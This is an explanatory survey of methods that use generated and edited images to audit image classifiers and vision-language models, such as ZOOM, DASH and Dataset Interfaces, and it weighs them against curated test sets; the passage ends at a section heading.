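# Whether generated counterfactual test cases can replace curated test sets in machine learning audits

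## What an audit asks of its test data

In a machine learning audit, a trained model's developer or an outsider tests the model to find out where it goes wrong and how often. The auditor runs inputs through the model being tested, called the target model, and compares its outputs with the correct answers. These inputs have usually come from a curated test set, which contains real photographs, sentences or records that people have collected, selected and labelled for evaluation. Auditors can now also use generative models, which produce images and text on request, to create test inputs. An auditor can request inputs with specific features, including pairs that differ in a single detail, and check whether that difference changes the target model's output.

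If a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gets 96 percent of its test set right, an auditor might still reasonably wonder whether eye colour affects its predictions. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses without using any test images. They found that their cat/dog classifier reacted unusually strongly to green eyes and vertical pupils, cat-like traits that rarely appear in photographs of dogs.

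The 96 percent accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier mistakes green-eyed dogs for cats. If the test set holds 5,000 dogs and ten of them have green eyes, the classifier could classify all ten as cats and lose only 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy on dogs. If the labels record only the species, the auditor has to look through the photographs to find those ten.

### Why nobody has the balanced test set

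The obvious remedy is a test set with plenty of green-eyed dogs in it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) show the work this involves. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that was for years the standard measure of image classification. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Many results had little to do with the query, so they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the valid ones. For the original ImageNet, at least ten such workers labelled each image, and the curators dropped the labels on which the workers disagreed, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

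Newer test sets of people also require consent, and the subjects describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony AI built for fairness testing. The team collected 28,703 images, at nearly $11 each before fixed costs, and kept 10,318. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers worked on the dataset at least part-time over two to three years. The project also used 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers, according to the dataset's documentation, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025).

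It is easier to buy a large test set than a balanced one. An attribute is any nameable property of an input, such as eye colour, background or lighting. Suppose an auditor wants to balance a set of dog photographs across ten yes/no attributes, such as green eyes, collar, snow and indoor light. These give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so collecting 50 photographs of each would take 51,200 photographs. Even with 50 images per combination, if the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the 95 percent margin of error for each combination is about eight percentage points either way.

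Finding the photographs is harder than paying for them. If each attribute appears in one photograph in five, independently of the others, all ten appear together in about one in ten million, and a collector would have to go through nearly 490 million photographs to find 50. Real attributes are not independent, which makes some combinations more common and others practically nonexistent. Even with only four attributes, many groups in FHIBE are small. Age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone divide its images into 1,234 groups, which range from one image to 1,129, with a median of nine. Sony had specified a roughly even spread over 50 coarser groups, but Hutiri and Hoag report that crowdsourcing did not achieve it.

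Simple comparisons between groups can mislead when a test set isn't balanced. On FHIBE, person detectors did better on people with darker skin, but on FACET, another fairness dataset, they did better on people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the conflict to other differences between the photographs, such as body pose and how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the skin-tone difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at images showing most of the body. Similarly, if most of the green-eyed dogs in a test set are huskies in snow, a difference in accuracy between eye colors could be due to the breed or the background.

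An auditor does not always need all 1,024 cells. An auditor studying the attributes two at a time could in principle use 200 photographs to put 50 in every cell of every two-way table, if each photograph could be made to have a prescribed set of ten attributes. Generative models appeal to auditors largely because they can produce images to such specifications, which nobody can do with real photographs.

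### The counterfactual test case

A generated case is a test input made wholly or partly by a generative model, here called the generator. The most important kind for audits is the counterfactual test case, which differs from a source input in one intended respect while the correct answer stays the same. For example, an auditor might have the generator change only the eye color in a real photograph of a dog, from brown to green. The correct answer is still "dog", and since breed, pose and lighting are identical in the two pictures, they cannot explain a change in the audited model's output.

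The idea of changing one attribute and keeping the rest fixed is older than image generators. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a hiring experiment in which faculty members rated identical résumés for a laboratory manager's job, some under the name John and some under Jennifer, and favoured John. This is harder to do with photographs of people than with names on résumés. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) calls it impossible in practice to obtain a real picture of the same individual with only the sex changed, and uses edited images instead.

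Image generators learn from large collections of pictures to produce new ones. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how diffusion models do this. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network to predict that noise. The trained network can then remove noise step by step until a picture emerges, guided by a text prompt. For editing, the system takes both an existing picture and an instruction.

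An image-text scorer measures how well a caption fits a picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the scorer that recurs in this literature, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes those lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. An auditor can use the similarity to check whether "a dog with green eyes" fits the edited picture better than it fits the original.

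Such checks are necessary because generators often change too little or too much. Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, set three requirements for an edited face. It must still be a plausible picture of the same person (validity), it must show the requested attribute (correctness), and no other attribute on a given list may have changed (specificity). The specificity check therefore misses changes to attributes that nobody listed. Any difference the generator introduces besides the requested one is an unintended change. If the dog's ears grow more pointed as its eyes turn green, the auditor has measured the effect of both changes. An audit also needs label preservation, which means that the edit must not change the correct answer. Green eyes don't change it, but vertical pupils, a smaller muzzle and pointed ears together may at some point make the animal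 a cat, and then a classifier is right to change its answer.

### Three things it resembles

A synthetic probe is a generated case with no source input behind it. The auditor asks an image generator for "a green-eyed dog on a sofa" and records whether the target model gets it right. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) equips its auditing software with one tool that makes images from a prompt and another that edits existing ones. A probe can expose an error, but it cannot by itself show whether the eyes or something else, such as the sofa, caused it, because there is no otherwise identical image of a brown-eyed dog for comparison.

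Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered to make a model fail, usually in ways people cannot perceive. For example, faint noise across a photograph of a dog may change a classifier's output to "cat" while the picture looks the same. A security team would want to know about this weakness, but it has no name in ordinary language, and it does little to help an auditor predict which dogs the classifier will get wrong in normal use.

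Counterfactual explanations have the most confusing name. They account for one decision by giving the closest input that would have changed it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a rejected loan applicant who learns that a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan would have secured approval. Explanations and adversarial examples can both come from the same calculation, a search for the input x′ that minimises

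d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

where x is the original input, f the model and y the output that the searcher wants. The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the output towards y, and λ sets the balance between them. For Freiesleben a main difference lies in the true answer. An adversarial example must get a wrong output, whereas the applicant with the higher salary may well deserve the loan.

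A counterfactual test case holds the true answer fixed, and the auditor can choose which attribute to change before seeing any output. In practice, counterfactual and adversarial test cases overlap. Luo and colleagues run an adversarial search, but over nameable attributes rather than pixels, and they add terms to the calculation that discourage a change in the true answer.

### Sensitivity and failure rate

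The green-eyes edit measures sensitivity, which is how much the target model's output changes when one attribute changes. Luo and colleagues compute it as the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many images, where f(x) is the model's probability for the original and f(x′) is its probability for the edited version at the point where the edit has the most effect. Sensitivity differs from failure rate, which is the share of inputs from a stated population that the target model gets wrong. If an edit lowers a dog image's "dog" score from 0.99 to 0.60, it adds substantially to the sensitivity but doesn't affect the failure rate, because the model still answers "dog".

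Even when the answers do flip, the two can come apart. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 4 percent of dogs with brown eyes, and on 60 percent of the same dogs after the edit. That is a 56-point effect, and an alarming one. But suppose that one dog in 500 among the photographs that users send has green eyes. The failure rate on dogs in use is then

0.998 × 4% + 0.002 × 60% = 4.11%

compared with 4 percent if no dog had green eyes. The flaw causes about one extra error per thousand photographs. Dim light might have a much weaker effect, raising errors from 4 to 10 percent, but if three photographs in ten are dim the failure rate climbs to 5.8 percent. The weaker sensitivity does sixteen times the damage.

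Although green eyes are rare, the owner of a green-eyed dog has a 60 percent chance of getting a wrong answer. When the inputs are people, that may be the most important number. Sensitivity is therefore a useful measure in its own right, not an inferior substitute for the failure rate. But an audit needs real data to establish that only one dog in 500 has green eyes, because that can't be learned from edited photographs, however many are generated.

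### Four jobs for a test set

Whether generated cases can replace a curated set depends on what the auditor uses the set for. Auditors use test sets in four main ways, and a substitute that works for one can be useless for another.

The first use of test data in an audit is to find inputs on which the target model is wrong. A picture of a green-eyed dog that the model labels "cat" is useful here even if it is unrepresentative. To replace a curated set for this purpose, generated cases must reveal errors that the model also makes on comparable real inputs, but they need not reveal all of them. Finding no errors is weak evidence that the model makes none, whether the cases are generated or come from a curated set with only ten green-eyed dogs.

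Auditors also want to predict how much a model's performance will rise or fall under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data the model was developed on and the data it is used on. A shift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or when an app's users begin to send pictures taken in snow. The auditor might predict a fall from 94 to 88 percent. For this purpose, "replace" means that the performance gap between two generated sets, one with snow and one without, matches the gap between two real ones. The scores themselves can be wrong. If flaws in the generated pictures lower the model's score by three points on both sets, the gap stays the same. To confirm the match, the auditor needs a reference set of real data against which to compare results on generated cases.

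A buyer choosing between five classifiers needs only their order. Generated cases can replace a curated set for ranking if they show high rank agreement with real data, meaning that they put the models in the same order. There is encouraging evidence that order is robust, although it comes from comparing real images with other real images. On the rebuilt ImageNet set of Recht and colleagues, every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The exceptions were near-ties, as when the original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, both with 72.2 percent on the new images. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, reads this as proof that a test set can rank models well even when its absolute scores are wrong, but warns that this is not a general law. Models can change places if developers have trained some of them more than others towards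 a particular test.

Test data must meet the strictest requirements when an audit estimates how often a model fails in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that an error rate on a test set can stand for the error rate on a population if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from that population, and sufficiently numerous. Generated cases can do well on the first condition, since no developer has spent years tuning models against them, and very well on the third. They cannot meet the second, because the auditor and the generator together determine how often each feature appears, such as green eyes in dogs. To replace a curated set for this purpose, generated cases would have to reproduce both the model's errors and the frequencies of everything that causes them.

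Curated sets do not fully meet the second condition either. Recht and colleagues followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could and collected 10,000 images, which gave a sampling error of about one point. The accuracies they measured still differed from the original ones by more than ten points. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which means that much of a model's score depended on how people had cleaned the data. If a model's accuracy on a generated set differs by five points from its accuracy on a curated one, the generated set's estimate is therefore not necessarily wrong by five points.

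## Searching for failures with no test images

The green-eyes finding came from an attempt to diagnose models without a test set, which Luo and colleagues called "relatively unexplored" in 2023. Their method, ZOOM, needs only the target model and a list of words such as "green eyes" or "bangs". The generator StyleGAN2-ADA makes the images, and CLIP links them to the words. Diffusion models have since overtaken that generator, so ZOOM is now dated, but many later searches keep its central idea of using the target model's output to steer the generator towards errors.

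### From a word to an edited picture

StyleGAN makes an image from a style vector, a long list of numbers that control features such as hair and eye shape. ZOOM has to find which of these numbers correspond to the auditor's words. For eyeglasses, it subtracts the numbers CLIP gives for "a face" from those it gives for "a face with eyeglasses". The difference is a direction in CLIP's text space that represents the glasses alone.

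A conversion table then turns this text direction into an edit direction for the style vector. The table comes from an earlier editing system, StyleCLIP, which builds it by changing one style number at a time and recording how CLIP's encoding of the picture moves. ZOOM sets the small entries of the result to zero, so that weakly related style numbers stay as they were. The edited image is

x′ = G(s + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N)

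where G is the generator, s is the style vector of the original image, each d is an edit direction scaled to length one, and each weight w sets how far to push in that direction. Weights can be negative, so a search on "beard" can also remove one. The original image comes from the generator too, which means that no real photograph enters the audit at any point.

The search adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At each step it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a quantity called the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The loss has three terms:

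L = α·L_target + β·L_struct + γ·L_attr

L_target falls as the target model's output approaches the opposite of its original answer. L_struct rises when the edited picture drifts from the original in contrast, background or shape. L_attr penalises changes to the attribute being classified. In an audit of an eyeglasses classifier, it penalises adding or removing glasses, which would be the easiest way to change the answer but would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. The constants α, β and γ balance the three terms. After every step, the method clamps each weight between −ε and ε, because exaggerated edits distort the picture.

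### A worst case within the search range

To compare attributes, ZOOM runs the search on one at a time and scores each by its sensitivity, the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|. The score is a worst-case measure because x′ is the edited image at the end of the search. Suppose a classifier gives a dog a "dog" probability of 0.95 for every eye colour in the permitted range except one vivid green, which lowers it to 0.25. That image scores 0.70, although nearly all changes of eye colour have no effect.

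The result is only the worst case that the search found. Luo and colleagues tried two versions of gradient descent on their perceived-age classifier. One flipped the classifier's answer on 67 percent of images and the other on 50 percent, but the more successful version also changed the original pictures more. The result also depends on the list of attribute words. With five attributes, the search flipped the age classifier on 62 percent of images. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91 percent, and a longer search raised it to 93 percent. None of these figures is a failure rate in the sense used in the previous section, because the classifier stayed the same and only the search changed.

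Luo and colleagues normalise the scores in ZOOM's published histograms, so a tall bar shows that an attribute matters more than the others on the list, though it may still matter little. The comparison also assumes that equal limits on the weights allow comparable edits. A push of 30 units towards "bangs" may change a face far more visibly than the same push towards "pale skin", and the formula does not correct for that.

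### Planted biases

Such a histogram is hard to check because the auditor lacks the labelled, balanced test set needed to do so. Luo and colleagues therefore built classifiers with a known flaw. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, they took 10,000 images of young people with bangs and 10,000 of older people without, but only 100 of young people without bangs and 100 of older people with them. A classifier trained on these 20,200 images to recognise youth should rely heavily on bangs, and bangs had the highest bar in ZOOM's histogram. The same happened when they planted other attributes, such as lipstick.

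Luo and colleagues also repeated the analysis with AttGAN, a generator trained on CelebA's labels to edit 15 attributes separately. Bangs again had the highest bar, but the other bars were lower than ZOOM's. They attribute the lower bars to AttGAN's better separation of the attributes. If they are right, part of the height of ZOOM's lesser bars comes from unintended changes. This hardly matters when one planted attribute has a much higher bar than the rest, but it matters a good deal for an ordinary classifier, which may have only lesser bars.

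Two further checks examined the edited images themselves. The first used CLIP to measure which attributes had changed in 1,000 images, and they were mostly the intended ones. But CLIP had also been used to choose the edit directions and constrain the search, so a blind spot in CLIP would go unnoticed at all three stages. The second check used 34 people in two groups. The groups identified edited human faces 62 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did no better than chance on animals. They judged that the edit had left the correct answer unchanged for 94 and 91 percent of human faces and for 90 and 88 percent of animal faces. For the remaining 6 to 12 percent, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, so those flips can't simply be counted as errors.

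Recovering a planted bias shows that the whole process can work, from the word to the edit to the score. But this test was easy, because 99 percent of the young faces in the training set had bangs, the auditor had put "bangs" on the list, and the generator could draw them. Natural biases are usually weaker, and several may act together. The test also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because every histogram has a highest bar, even when the classifier has no serious flaw. ZOOM's eyeglasses classifier, trained in the normal way, was most sensitive to bushy eyebrows. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because eyebrows sit next to glasses. That explanation is plausible, but the success with bangs is not much evidence for it.

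*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique, which searches a trained classifier for the concepts that drive its decisions, using real images labelled by class but not by bias. The method recovered the known misleading cue on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, two standard test beds with planted biases. On CelebA, where the biases are natural, the concepts it found only partly matched gender, the attribute suggested by the dataset's labels. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts still raised accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points on the group of CelebA images where the classifier was least accurate, so the mismatch was not simply a mistake. The gender label may be a poor description of what the classifier uses. If so, an audit scored against annotated attributes will mark some correct findings as wrong.

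### Training on the failures

If the failures that ZOOM generates matter for real photographs, fixing them should make a classifier better on those photographs. Luo and colleagues tried this by training classifiers on a mixture of CelebA photographs and ZOOM's edited images. They measured flip resistance, the share of edited images on which the classifier kept its original answer, using 10,000 images and 25 search steps for each. For the perceived-age classifier, flip resistance rose from 19.54 to 97.36 percent, and accuracy on real CelebA images rose from 86.10 to 86.29 percent. For a big-lips classifier, flip resistance rose from 14.12 to 99.19 percent and accuracy from 74.36 to 75.39 percent.

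The age classifier went from being fooled by four attacks in five to resisting nearly all of them, but it still misclassified about one real photograph in seven. The combinations that fooled it may be rare in CelebA, so fixing those failures helps few of the people in that test set, though the combinations could be common elsewhere. Or the classifier may have learned little more than to ignore this particular generator's edits. The published figures are consistent with both explanations. An auditor would need real photographs of the rare combinations to distinguish between them.

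Part of the difference also comes from how the two tests define success. Each edited image was labeled for training with the classifier's own answer on the unedited picture, and flip resistance measures whether that answer stays the same after the edit. A classifier that mistakes a 60-year-old for young both before and after the edit has resisted the flip, and one that answered "young" for every face would have perfect flip resistance. Accuracy on real images counts correct answers, which a curated test set can measure but ZOOM cannot.

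### What ZOOM still needed

ZOOM works without a test set, but the auditor must still know which attributes to test, because ZOOM scores only those on its list. Luo and colleagues count the need for this domain knowledge among their main limitations. The search also needs gradients, which an auditor can calculate only with access to the model's internals, so a company's public interface is normally not enough. Luo and colleagues also assume that CLIP is unbiased and covers every relevant attribute.

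StyleGAN was also limited because each version covers a narrow range of pictures. The main experiments used one version trained on human faces and another trained on animal faces, and Luo and colleagues report that StyleGAN has trouble with anything outside its domain. Text-to-image diffusion models largely removed this restriction. They are trained on captioned pictures from across the web and can draw a dog in snow or a crayfish in a net on request. Systems such as Dataset Interfaces and LANCE use them to test one stated change at a time. Diffusion models also made it practical to search for failures without a list.

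### Letting the errors name themselves

The year before ZOOM appeared, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) at DeepMind presented a method that doesn't need the list, in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They used the text-to-image model Imagen to generate huge numbers of pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", then ran them through a standard ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, and collected the mistakes. A captioning model, Flamingo, described the misclassified pictures, and the team treated each description as a hypothesis about what caused the error. If a caption mentioned a flower, they generated new flies on flowers and checked whether the failure rate was higher than for flies in general. Finally, they cut the caption down to the phrase responsible for the failures.

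The procedure treats the classifier as a black box and requires a lot of computation. Wiles and colleagues chose an incorrect label for each class and generated images until the classifier had given that label to 20 of them. Finding 20 images of Persian cats that it labeled as snow leopards took 9.1 million images. The three classes in the table below took about 15 million in total.

| Class | Failure rate, plain prompt | Phrase found by the search | Failure rate with the phrase | Failure rate on real ImageNet test images |
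|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | "the background is green" | 0.64% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 18% |

The net raised the rate at which the classifier called a crayfish a chain-link fence from about one in 200,000 pictures to 1.73 percent. The new rate is 3,721 times as high, mainly because the error is so rare without the net.

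As the last column shows, the classifier failed on real photographs 17 to 145 times as often as on images generated with the plain prompt. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator draws unusually typical specimens. The 0.11 percent failure rate on generated Persian cats therefore greatly understates the rate on real ones. The search for phrases doesn't depend on that rate being right, however, because it compares generated images with other generated images.

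The 2022 evidence that the phrases also matter for real photographs is weak. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to collect 30 pictures for each of four queries. The number of flies misclassified as "bee" rose from zero to two when the flies were on flowers, and the number of crayfish misclassified as "chain-link fence" rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in nets. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but if the flowers and nets made no difference, both "bee" errors would still fall among the flies on flowers about one time in four, and all four "chain-link fence" errors would fall among the crayfish in nets about one time in 18. Two other image generators gave similar results, so the failures are unlikely to be specific to Imagen.

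Random generation also misses failures. When Wiles and colleagues tried a scene of their own choosing, Persian cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15 percent, nearly 13 times the rate for the green background that their system had found. The system probably missed this failure because Imagen seldom generates a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to. Generated images can also overrepresent rare cases. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but nine in a hundred were blue in a sample of the generated images. A search of this kind is best at finding failures in scenes that the generator often produces, and as Wiles and colleagues point out, it "cannot prove their absence" anywhere.

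### Steering the generator

A more direct route is to combine ZOOM's gradients with a diffusion model. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, start from the prompt "a photograph of" followed by a class name, and then adjust the random noise from which the picture grows and the numerical encoding of the prompt. Since neither has to correspond to anything a person could have written, the search can reach pictures that no list of attributes would have suggested. To find errors without labels, they use two classifiers, f and g, and look for the image x that maximises

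p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where each p is the probability that a classifier gives to class y. If f is nearly certain that the picture shows a waffle iron and g is nearly certain that it doesn't, one of them must have a problem.

The classifier f, a version of CLIP that labels pictures by comparing them with class names, mistook plain waffles for waffle irons, a spoon on a wooden table for a wooden spoon, and stone bridges for steel arch bridges. Each time, the picture matched part of the class name. Augustin and colleagues then looked for real pictures of the same kinds in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and found that CLIP made the same errors on them. They also checked ImageNet's own validation set, where CLIP had mislabelled 14 percent of the viaducts as steel arch bridges. The curated set therefore already contained examples of this failure, and the generated images showed where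 to look for them.

Disagreement between classifiers can't completely replace labels, because somebody still has to look at the picture to judge whether either answer is right. In another comparison, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that one classifier called "goblet" and the other "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong, because ImageNet has no class for what the images show. The search also misses errors that both classifiers share, since it only finds images on which they disagree.

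Findings are also harder to describe without ZOOM's list of attributes. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, move an image's encoding in the direction that most increases the target model's output, with no preset attributes and no penalty terms. To report what has changed, they train a small model for each attribute on labelled photographs and compare its predictions before and after the edit, so they still need attribute labels to describe what the search finds. Nothing in their search prevents an edit from changing the true label, either. On handwritten digits, it turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending one of the strokes, and a classifier that then answers "9" is correct. The edited images therefore help explain the classifier's decisions, but they are poor test cases until someone checks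 their labels.

The more strongly a generator is steered towards images that the classifier gets wrong, the more likely those images are to stop showing the intended object. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, varied the steering strength while attacking a ResNet-50 trained on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in different surroundings. The classifier was wrong on 8.6 percent of the generated images at a strength of 1, 40.2 percent at 10 and 73.8 percent at 50. Beyond 20, however, many more of the images no longer showed the intended object, and an aeroplane became hard to recognise. Raising a second setting, which keeps the image closer to its intended category, cut the error rate from 41.3 to 15.9 percent. The same classifier was wrong on 17.1 percent of real photographs from familiar surroundings.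 An auditor could get very different error rates from this generator by changing the settings, so it would be meaningless to report one as a property of the classifier.

Yu and colleagues use labelled validation images to learn what each category looks like and where the classifier tends to fail, and they do not claim to work without test data. Their method needs surprisingly few of these images. The error rate on generated images was 39.4 percent using a tenth of the validation set, compared with 41.2 percent using the full set.

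They also repeated the training experiment that had produced little improvement on real photographs for Luo and colleagues. Adding the generated failures to the training data raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on real NICO++ photographs from 82.9 to 85.1 percent, and on photographs with surroundings absent from its training data from 69.6 to 71.5 percent. Mixup, a standard method that blends pairs of training images without searching for failures, reached 84.2 and 70.7 percent, so the search itself may account for less than a point of each gain. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that generated failures carry information about real ones than the full gains suggest. Training on failures from two earlier methods, which were worse at preserving the category, often made the classifiers less accurate than before.

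### Handing the guesswork to an agent

An auditor can also have a language model propose the attributes to test, instead of steering the generator with gradients. SAIA, the system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and checks the target model's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the suspected attribute. If the scores don't differ as predicted, it starts again. It can run for up to ten rounds, but most runs end after two to four. According to its results, CLIP relies partly on classroom settings to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

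SAIA's developers tested it on planted biases at a much larger scale than ZOOM's developers did. They built 130 models by joining an object detector to a second detector that lowers the score when some condition is missing, for example when a bird is not on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' behaviour better than earlier systems' descriptions did. The predictions were less accurate when the planted bias ran against stereotype, such as an apron detector that prefers men, and the developers suspect that the language model's learned associations limit which biases it tests for. On another ten models with two planted biases each, SAIA found both in four of the five models that required the two attributes together. When either attribute alone was enough, it found both in only one model out of five, probably because it stopped after the first. Natural models may also have several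 flaws, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a single confident finding rules out others.

### Using generated images to find real ones

A generated failure always leaves the doubt that the model stumbled over some artefact of the generator. The most convincing answer so far comes from a search that uses generated pictures only as bait. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for objects that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, report seeing when they are not there. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might prompt the error. The system then adjusted the picture generated from each description so as to minimise

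−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p_det)

where p("Yes") is the probability that the target model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and p_det is an independent detector's confidence that the object is there. The second term stops the search from simply drawing the object.

The system next retrieved the nearest real images from a web collection, kept those on which the target model made the same mistake, and looked for more like them. Across three target models, this produced over 950,000 real images in more than 19,000 clusters. For one of the three, PaliGemma, using the target model to guide the search led to 221,700 images, compared with 99,300 when the search used only the written descriptions. The guided search also found associations that few people would have thought to list. For example, PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads are called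 leopard beads.

No person labels anything in this process, so its accuracy depends on the detector. Augustin and colleagues examined ten images for each object and found that 5.2 percent did contain it and 7.8 percent were ambiguous. They then checked POPE, a widely used benchmark for the same error built on human-labelled photographs, and found a higher rate of labelling problems. Of the 137 cases where PaliGemma answered "yes" and POPE's labels counted the answer as a mistake, 25.5 percent did contain the object and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous.

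DASH still gives no failure rate for users' pictures, because it collects only images that fool the model. These images are also partly specific to the model they were collected for. On average, images found for other models fooled one further system 60 percent of the time and another only 11 percent, so an auditor cannot assume that two models share the same weak points. When Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on its own failures, its accuracy on a separate, human-checked set of such images rose from 56.4 to 68.0 percent, while its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2 to 86.4 percent. As with ZOOM, the training improved accuracy mainly on the kind of test that had found the failures, although here the test used real photographs.

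The searches published in 2026 concentrate on vision-language models, where the question can cause a failure as easily as the image can. *FuzzingRL* (2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, to vary the wording and difficulty of questions. It organises the questions under 24 preset abilities, so it again uses a kind of list, though the entries are more general than "bangs" or "green eyes". *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a separate model to generate questions that the target model gets wrong. This model adapts to the weaknesses it finds, but somebody still has to supply a dataset of images.

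*VLTest* (October 2026) alters both the picture and the question and needs only the target model's answers. It also tests each change separately to establish that a failure comes from the combination. A failure counts only if an automated judge confirms the expected answer. With the same budget, VLTest's generators found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures as two older tools. The judge rejected nearly a fifth of the candidates. When people checked a sample of the failures reported by VLTest's default version, they agreed with 89 to 95 percent of them.

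## Testing an image model on one chosen change

An auditor often already suspects a specific weakness and doesn't need to search for one. For example, they may suspect that an image classifier does badly on objects lying in grass. To test this, they need two sets of pictures that differ in the grass and, ideally, in nothing else. The four main ways of making such pictures differ in how much of the picture they hold fixed.

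| Method | What stays fixed | What the auditor needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a text-to-image model | The wording of the prompt, apart from the change | A class name and a description of the change | The generator's typical object differs from the dataset's |
| Tailoring the generator to the dataset | The usual look of the class in that dataset | Example images of every class | The pictures copy the dataset's habits |
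| Editing a real photograph | Most of one particular photograph | Labelled photographs | The edit alters the object as well, or barely alters anything |
| Rendering a 3D scene | Every setting except one | 3D models of the objects and their surroundings | Few objects have good models, and some materials look wrong |

### A plate in the grass

Writing prompts is the easiest option. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass" and ran the pictures through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The classifier labeled 2 percent of them correctly.

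The 2 percent reflected both the grass and the empty plates. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while nearly all of Stable Diffusion's were empty, even when the prompt was simply "a photo of a plate". An auditor who set out to test only grass and stopped at that figure would report that grass alone makes plates almost unrecognisable to this classifier.

Real photographs from a search engine can have the same flaw. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, almost all the plates in the results were empty too, perhaps because people who photograph a full plate name the food in the caption.

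### One learned word per class

Vendrow and colleagues reduced the mismatch by fitting the generator to the dataset's own plates. They used Textual Inversion, a technique that adds an invented word to a text-to-image model's vocabulary. The model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Textual Inversion freezes the rest of the model and adjusts only the embedding of the new word, S, so as to minimise, in simplified form, the average of

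‖ε − ε̂(x + ε, "a photo of a S")‖²

where x is a training image of the class, ε is random noise added to that image, and ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise. This is the same error that the model's original training minimised. After 3,000 steps on ImageNet's pictures of plates, the word stands for plates as ImageNet shows them, food included. Vendrow and colleagues repeated this for all 1,000 classes and called the resulting system ImageNet*.

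The auditor then uses the new word in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a S in the grass". This also works for things that are hard to describe, such as a breed of dog that the generator doesn't know by name.

Some pictures still lack the plate or the grass, so CLIP compares each one with two captions, "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass". The system discards any picture that scores too low on either. For the object, Vendrow and colleagues set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of the scores of real validation photographs, so the filter would also reject one real photograph in five. For the change, they looked at a few pictures at various scores and chose the lowest score at which every picture showed the change.

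Some changes were harder to produce than others. The filters passed 80.3 percent of the pictures of objects in grass, 48.3 percent of those in rain, and 29.9 percent of those with a person beside the object. For difficult changes, some classes had no pictures left. Vendrow and colleagues counted only classes with at least five pictures that passed, and they used the same classes for the unchanged baseline. Using the same classes makes the comparison fairer, but the five-picture minimum excludes the combinations that the generator draws worst.

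In a Mechanical Turk study of five changes, workers found both the object and the intended change more often in ImageNet* pictures than in Bing's results. Pictures retrieved from LAION showed the change about as often as ImageNet* pictures did, but more often lacked the object.

### Grass or emptiness

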